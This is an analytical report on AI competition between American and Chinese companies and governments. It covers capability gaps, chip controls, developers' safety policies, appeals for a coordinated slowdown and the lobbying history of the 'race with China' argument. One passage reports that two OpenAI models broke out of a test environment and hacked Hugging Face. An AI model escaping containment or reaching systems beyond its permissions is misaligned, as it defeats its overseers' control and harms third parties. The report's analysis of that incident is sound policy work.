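# How Competition Between AI Companies Is Repeated Between States, and the Prospects for International AI Agreements

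## Two AI races, between companies and between states

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to build the most capable models, and in 2026 almost all the leading companies are American or Chinese. The US and Chinese governments increasingly describe AI as the same sort of contest between their countries. The description matters because people who believe they are in a race will accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and because an international agreement to slow AI development would have to restrain the companies as well as the governments that signed it.

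In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper from June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between around five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and the other between two superpowers. He likens the companies to the mafia families of *The Godfather* and the superpowers to the nuclear rivals of the late 1950s and early 1960s. He also claims that a calmer relationship between Washington and Beijing would leave the American companies with less need to fight one another. He supports this mostly with historical analogy, which can make the claim plausible but can't establish that either race drives the other.

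Neither race has an agreed finish line. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would come after that. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general.) *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no shared definition of either "AGI" or "race", and its editors point to another article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former US diplomat, doubts that there is a finish line at all. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but AI improves continuously, and Scott expects any early lead to be short-lived.

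### The developers and the gap between them

A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (partly British) and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Europe has the French company Mistral, whose best model ranked 114th on the leaderboard Ferguson consulted.

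The research group Epoch AI combines test results into a single capability index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Government testers have since reached similar estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, in research reported by NDTV, estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

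Other sources express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 percent, from Stanford's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. Percentages and months can describe the same gap, although these percentages sound much smaller than seven months. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. That is about level with OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, and well below the 154.0 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks before DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap could be given as 6 percent or as seven and a half months.

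In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 called into question estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence shortly after its release. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up" and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. That was probably too strong. The joint tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, so the size of the gap depends on the skill. By late November, it was also unclear whether the gap was still narrowing, as *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall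 behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. A fair rough estimate for general capability is four to nine months, though K3 is evidence that the gap can briefly be much smaller.

### Why chips matter

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, explains why it matters so much to AI development. Over the past decade, developers found that the best way to build a capable system is to train a large neural network on a lot of data, rather than write human knowledge into it by hand. Each round of training adjusts the network's internal numbers, which takes arithmetic, so a bigger network with more data needs more chips or more time. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts hard problems and learns from feedback. Every attempt uses compute, and so does every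 answer the finished model gives to a customer.

The relation is loose, though. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it labels speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, is about 4.2 × 10²⁴, more than a hundred times less. Yet the two models scored 147.4 and 145.1. Chinese developers have clearly got a lot out of limited hardware, but how they did so is in dispute. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts say this is not the only explanation. Training a model on the answers of a more capable one, called distillation, lets a follower save some of the compute the leader used.

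Even so, governments can intervene most easily in chips, because advanced chips are physical goods with very few makers, while algorithms are easy to copy and model weights can be sent across a border in minutes. In Brundage's simplified account of the supply chain, American companies such as Nvidia work with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China cannot buy those machines and so, as Ferguson notes, cannot make advanced chips at scale and at reasonable cost. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they take years of investment and a lot of power. The main instrument so far has been export controls, which require a licence to sell certain foreign buyers listed goods or services, here mainly advanced chips.

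Recent reporting gives some idea of how effective this point of intervention is. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing power. Z.AI has already missed the planned November date for its next flagship. One source attributes that delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, so some of the obstruction came from rival companies rather than a state. These are anonymous accounts of what companies expect, and it will take several more releases to see whether the slowdown is real.

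### How a company race can become a state race

Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival may otherwise get ahead. Suppose a developer wants three more months to test a model. If a rival releases first, the developer may lose customers and investors, so it cuts the testing short. The rival can reason the same way, and both end up doing less testing than either wanted. Mirroring occurs when the incentives and arguments that drive competition between developers reappear between governments. This could happen in at least three ways.

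The incentives to race might arise separately among companies and among states, in which case the two governments would race even if no executive ever spoke to an official. Brundage argues that both companies and countries will be tempted to cut corners, because AI is hard to make safe and there are benefits to being first. Among states, this problem has long been called the security dilemma. Sarah Kreps, in the opening paper of Kreps and colleagues, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and each assumes the worst when neither can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kreps thinks AI worsens the dilemma because observers can count missiles but cannot easily measure progress inside private code and data.

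Kreps and Brundage disagree about what makes a race dangerous. Kreps sees the danger in a long period when neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster race could be safer if each side can observe the other's progress. Brundage regards the speed itself as the danger. The disagreement is largely about whether competitors under pressure would let each other see that much. Kreps concedes that a state betting on a temporary lead may resist being observed.

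A second possibility is that companies persuade governments. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lighter AI rules in the United States and argues that regulation would help China gain superiority. Ferguson, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that it raised more than $125 million in a year. Anthropic also cites competition with China, but in support of a different policy. In May 2026 it urged the United States to tighten restrictions on Chinese access to American compute and to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

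Governments may also come to treat their companies as national assets. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to make sure that state laws do not undermine a national strategy of "global AI dominance". Since private companies build the models, that strategy makes their commercial success a government aim. In China, the head of State Security, Chen Yixin, has called for the special protection of "national strategic assets" in an article that also deals with risks from frontier technologies, though it's not clear that Chen had AI companies in mind. Competition between states can then put more pressure on companies. Brundage expects governments to give their developers security help, subsidies and faster approval for data centres, all of which would let the developers move faster. A developer with a government behind it can also face a foreign government as well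 as foreign competitors. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers in this position in November 2026, with the US government and American AI companies clamping down on them at the same time.

In practice a single decision can fit all of these explanations. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. According to Ferguson, *Politico* attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar". The public record does not settle whether this was a president responding to a rival state, an adviser arguing against regulation, or an administration looking after its national champions.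 Comparing the timing of arguments across many episodes may be more informative. If companies persuaded officials, the argument should appear in company documents before government ones.

### Law binds companies, not governments

The main difference between the two races is that a government can bind competing companies by law, while no comparable authority can bind competing states. If every American developer had to test each model for three months before release, none would lose ground to another American developer by testing. Ferguson gives precedents from other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces aviation safety, the securities industry accepted regulation after the crash of 1929, and every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

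No comparable authority stands above the United States and China. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and if one of them cheats, the others must detect it and respond themselves. Kreps describes the resulting problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each is better off defecting whatever the other does. A state that reveals its AI programme while its rival does not gives up information and gets none in return. Companies can ruin each other, but only states have armed forces. Ferguson worries that China, because it is behind, might move to take political control of TSMC, and Brundage worries that a state might attack to stop a rival from reaching some decisive capability.

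This contrast needs two qualifications. First, the US federal government has mostly declined to use its power to regulate. The order that Trump finally signed in June 2026 asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson somewhat overstates the case when he says that neither race is regulated in any meaningful sense, since he himself cites around 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures that year. Second, a government's laws apply only within its borders. An American statute binds OpenAI but not Moonshot, so an American company can always object that a rule at home will help its competitors in Beijing. In this way, the lack of any authority over governments weakens their authority over companies.

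States do have one advantage over companies because there are fewer of them. Ferguson calls the United States and China a duopoly in advanced AI, and two parties may reach an agreement more easily than a dozen.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the race between companies is repeated between states, and each has limits. A developer's safety policy records what the company has said it will do if a rival pulls ahead. A clause allowing weaker safeguards in that case shows that the company foresaw the pressure, but not that it gave in. Lobbying records can show when an argument was made and who paid for it, but not whether it persuaded an official. Government conduct, such as budgets, licensing rules and military programmes, is harder to fake than speeches, but the same act often fits more than one motive.

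Game models show what follows from a set of assumptions about the players, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Simulation exercises put real people in the roles of leaders, which reproduces some of the confusion of a real crisis but not its stakes.

Past treaties are the only evidence on the prospects for restraint that records what rival states have actually done, though AI may not share the conditions in which they did it. The mandates of existing international bodies set out what those bodies may do now. Diplomacy, including the 2026 summits between Trump and Xi Jinping, shows what the two governments will publicly endorse. Draft agreements are proposals, useful mainly for showing which terms their drafters had to include to make a deal look workable. Verification studies can help establish whether inspectors could catch a violation, but not whether a government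 would let them in, which is a political question.

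## What developers' safety policies and public appeals show about competition

The largest AI developers publish safety policies that state which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, and what precautions they will take before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic and OpenAI both address competitors in these policies, but in nearly opposite ways.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

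Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of capability to required protections, and that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised that the company would not train or release potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

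Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is the companies' main defence against calls for unilateral restraint, meaning slowing down with no matching commitment from rivals.

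An appendix lists the situations in which the state of the competition does commit Anthropic to something. Most of them concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
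- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A close race between developers who distrust each other falls outside all of these. Suppose Anthropic and a rival are both a few months from a highly capable model, and Anthropic cannot tell how careful the rival is. The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to wait, because it has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that the rival is safe. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, but this is only a statement of intent. The appendix also does not distinguish American competitors from Chinese ones.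 The policy leaves Anthropic to judge whether a Chinese developer four to nine months behind counts as one that will "soon" have such a model. If it does, that developer's precautions could decide whether Anthropic has to delay.

Anthropic has also set rules for when it argues that its models add little to the risk others already impose. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make Anthropic's use of the argument more visible but still allow it.

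Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and several revisions loosened one part while tightening another.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, up from three; no fixed list of tests | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
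| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, commitments tied to competitors |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | | Clearer wording that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | | The trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
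| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined threshold for novel weapons, with no clear direction | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; narrower AI research threshold | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

The narrower threshold in version 3.4 matters for competition because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable". Anthropic will not consider the threshold crossed because of faster progress if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

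Anthropic attributes the February rewrite partly to competition. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed its promise in anticipation of pressure. It had also come to find fixed lists of controls too rigid. The timing suggests another possible reason. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which would have triggered further requirements. Even a company with no close rival might have wanted to loosen a rule that was about to bind it.

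A weakness of this defence is that any developer that believes itself more careful than the others can use it. If they all believe this, none of them stops.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause and its August pause

The "marginal risk" section of version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in an area of capability if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. For example, if a competitor released a model that could help make biological weapons, with no filter on such requests, OpenAI might relax its own biology filter, but could not relax its defences against hacking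 on the same grounds.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In one respect, it is stricter than Anthropic's appendix. OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic may go ahead unless it has evidence about its rivals that requires it to delay. OpenAI must also announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to see when a rival's conduct has changed OpenAI's rules.

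OpenAI's internal safety group also weighs the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a release's safeguards are good enough. The conditions on the adjustment clause do not apply to this ordinary judgement, so a rival's carelessness could affect a decision less visibly, without a formal adjustment.

By contrast, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused any internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements. It announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) called the pause one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging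 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring required about 20 percent extra compute.

So a company under heavy competitive pressure did slow down alone, which one would not expect from the collective-action argument. But the pause was short and partial, and OpenAI kept testing Astra throughout. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the pause. The episode shows that a developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but not whether it could withstand one of six months while its rivals carried on. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the adjustment clause may not remain in its 2025 form.

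Google DeepMind has a comparable policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Semafor reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. This opinion about the industry does not commit DeepMind to keeping or dropping any particular safeguard when a rival moves first.

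### The appeals for help in slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies came close to asking for someone to slow all the companies down, which is the obvious remedy if none can slow down alone. The signatories of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI and Thinking Machines. According to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), the Hugging Face hack prompted the statement.

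The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work. They wanted the option of slowing down later, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

The statement does not mention China, but it implies the condition by saying that "each company—and country—" is under pressure not to slow down alone and by calling for an international effort. Sutskever was more explicit in a personal comment, writing that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

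Executives went further in September. Pachocki wrote that no developer had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and monitoring to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports both statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined him in supporting a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China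 as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). The heads of all four leading American developers had now endorsed slowing down together, which left each free to continue until the others agreed.

There are reasons to suspect that these appeals are self-interested. A slowdown that bound everyone would protect the leading companies from being overtaken. OpenAI was also short of compute and had just stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Amodei's case there is a national interest as well as a commercial one. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, described his letter as geared towards safeguarding the American lead. That reading is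 partisan, but it fits Anthropic's advice to Washington in May to lock in the American lead.

Self-interest does not explain everyone who spoke up. Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence are not among the leaders whose position a slowdown would protect, and Coxon gave up a job. Statements require little sacrifice, so actions that require more are better evidence. OpenAI's August pause is one example. *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic decided to bring in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. That may be another example, although having evaluators on site is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

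### The administration's reply

The Trump administration had already rejected a pause before Amodei's call on 12 September. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Trump responded to Amodei in Ireland on 13 September. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Two days later, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on the same grounds and said AI companies could regulate themselves, although the executives had just said they could not.

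Bessent's reason for not pausing is that China won't, so an international agreement that committed China to a pause could satisfy his objection. It is harder to see what would satisfy Trump's, because his reason is that the winner takes everything. On that view, the United States should keep going even if China offered to stop, unless it thought it had already won.

Neither argument fully answers the July request, because the signatories had asked for an international effort, not for America to stop alone. The objection has more force against the September proposal, because a slowdown agreed only among American companies would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. How much of the American lead would be lost depends on how long the slowdown lasted. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks, the former AI "czar", put that lead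 at six to nine months. On that estimate, a complete three-month halt would use up a third to a half of the lead if China kept its present pace. A longer or open-ended halt could eliminate it.

Anthropic and Bessent give roughly the same reason for not pausing alone, except that Anthropic is talking about developers and Bessent about countries. Both assume that their rivals are less careful. Beijing could reason the same way and cite Trump's remarks as evidence that Washington will not stop. Hajdari found no sign in July that China wanted to slow down.

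The companies and the states differ in what they have offered. Anthropic has published conditions, though demanding ones, under which it would delay a model. Trump and Bessent named no Chinese commitment that would lead the United States to slow down, and by late September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) thought this put Trump at odds even with Xi. Beijing also may not see the American companies as a moderating influence. The Chinese experts Qi quoted believed that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China. On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a proposal for compatible national and international rules. Its heading "The United States should lead" is unlikely to change those experts' view.

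## How the argument for racing China passed from companies to government

American technology companies were warning Congress about Chinese competition years before Bessent and Trump cited it as a reason not to slow down. The most detailed history of the argument is *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which covers 2017 to 2025. Liu summarised much of it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in May.

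The study traces the argument through documents such as congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements and industry white papers, and compares it with what the speakers wanted from government. It finds that companies and investors invoked China to support chip export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and that the race they described bears little resemblance to Beijing's own priorities. The first finding does not depend on the second, since companies could exploit the claim of a race even if it were true.

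Hashim edits Transformer, whose main backer is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supports. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu works, and has funded two research bodies whose influence the article describes, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu discloses all of this. The article criticises the foundation's own grantees, which is somewhat reassuring. But the foundation works on catastrophic risks, so people it funds may be quick to distrust an argument that companies use against safety rules.

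### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

The argument began as a response to a plan, published by China's State Council in July 2017, to make the country the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative in the new stage of international competition". American officials could see that as a challenge without any lobbying from companies.

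Companies still took up the theme quickly. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

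Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used competition with China as an argument against regulation in 2018. The Senate had called him to testify after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. He told senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors" working under different rules. Two years earlier he had been campaigning to win over the Chinese government, and had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square as part of that effort.

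In military AI, the government also asked companies for help. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions in urging technology companies to work with the armed forces. Two suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget on the same grounds. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

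The National Security Commission on AI, a federal body, reported in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Transformer describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders. If so, asking whether the companies or the government made the argument first makes little sense, because executives were writing a government document.

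The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. According to Transformer, *WIRED* traced the key work behind the restrictions to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. In this case, the argument for racing China reached government through think tanks and universities at least as much as through companies.

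### The decisive lead and the "entente"

ChatGPT appeared a month after the chip controls. Senior Biden officials then grew more concerned about AGI, and the belief spread in Washington that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead that rivals could never reverse. Together these beliefs make a strong case for racing, because if a few months' lead can become permanent, falling a few months behind is worse than almost any risk taken to avoid it. Restricting chips was the obvious way to slow China down.

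Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". According to further passages from that report quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but said bluntly in private that every move was meant to keep China from beating the United States in AI.

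Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the same reasoning for a wider audience in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. That autumn, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The commission may have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner's circle, but the shared phrase is weak evidence of this, because the Manhattan Project is the first comparison most Americans would make when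 proposing a crash programme.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. A group of allied countries would expand their AI capacity quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the necessary chips. Once ahead, the allies would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

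The entente is a plan to win first and reach a settlement afterwards. In a pause agreement, by contrast, rivals accept limits while each still has something to give up. The entente would also require more of Beijing than restraint in AI, because China would have to change its political system to receive the economic benefits, and the Chinese Communist Party would be unlikely to agree to that.

Anthropic has since argued for global governance as well. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) objects that this requires cooperation with China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips, and finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance". This overstates the conflict, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. But each aim does make the other harder to achieve. In his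 September 2026 appeal for a slowdown, Amodei asked for negotiations with "authoritarian powers", as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether he was seeking an agreement or trying to extend the lead over China.

### China as an argument against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September. Opponents had also made several other arguments, so it is unclear whether this one defeated the bill.

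The campaign moved to Washington with the new administration. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had revoked Biden's AI order the day before, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks, then the White House AI "czar", cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

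OpenAI's 2025 submission on the administration's planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, used it to justify every proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, to have government agencies use more AI, and to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Looser copyright restrictions would have saved OpenAI money and legal trouble regardless of what China did.

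The Action Plan, published that July, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for faster approval of infrastructure and more government purchasing, both of which OpenAI had wanted. But Trump had asked for a plan to sustain America's "global AI dominance" within days of taking office, before OpenAI made its submission. It is therefore more plausible that OpenAI influenced the plan's measures than its aim. The investor Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz had used similar words even earlier, in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global dominance".

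By then both parties used this language. Biden had said in his farewell address that "America — not China" must lead AI development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar lines from a Senate hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Because senators and executives were using such similar language, their wording is poor evidence of who persuaded whom.

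Companies also paid to promote the argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one focused on AI policy in California and the other on supporting state candidates elsewhere who share its views.

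### The executive order of May 2026

Trump cited the American lead over China when he postponed an order on AI security on 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. The order would have created a voluntary review giving national security agencies up to 90 days of access to a model before its release. Officials had drafted it after Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

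*Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reconstructs the preceding day from reports in *Politico* and other outlets. White House officials thought that Sacks, who had left his post in March, supported the order. On Wednesday night he began to object that a later government could make the voluntary review mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump gave reporters nearly the same reason that day. No other private argument in this history was followed so quickly by a public decision.

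Even so, there are other explanations for the postponement. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that some of the people interviewed mentioned that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Vice President JD Vance had also said two days earlier that Trump wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries". Sacks therefore hardly needed to tell Trump about the race, though he may have convinced him that this order would slow America down.

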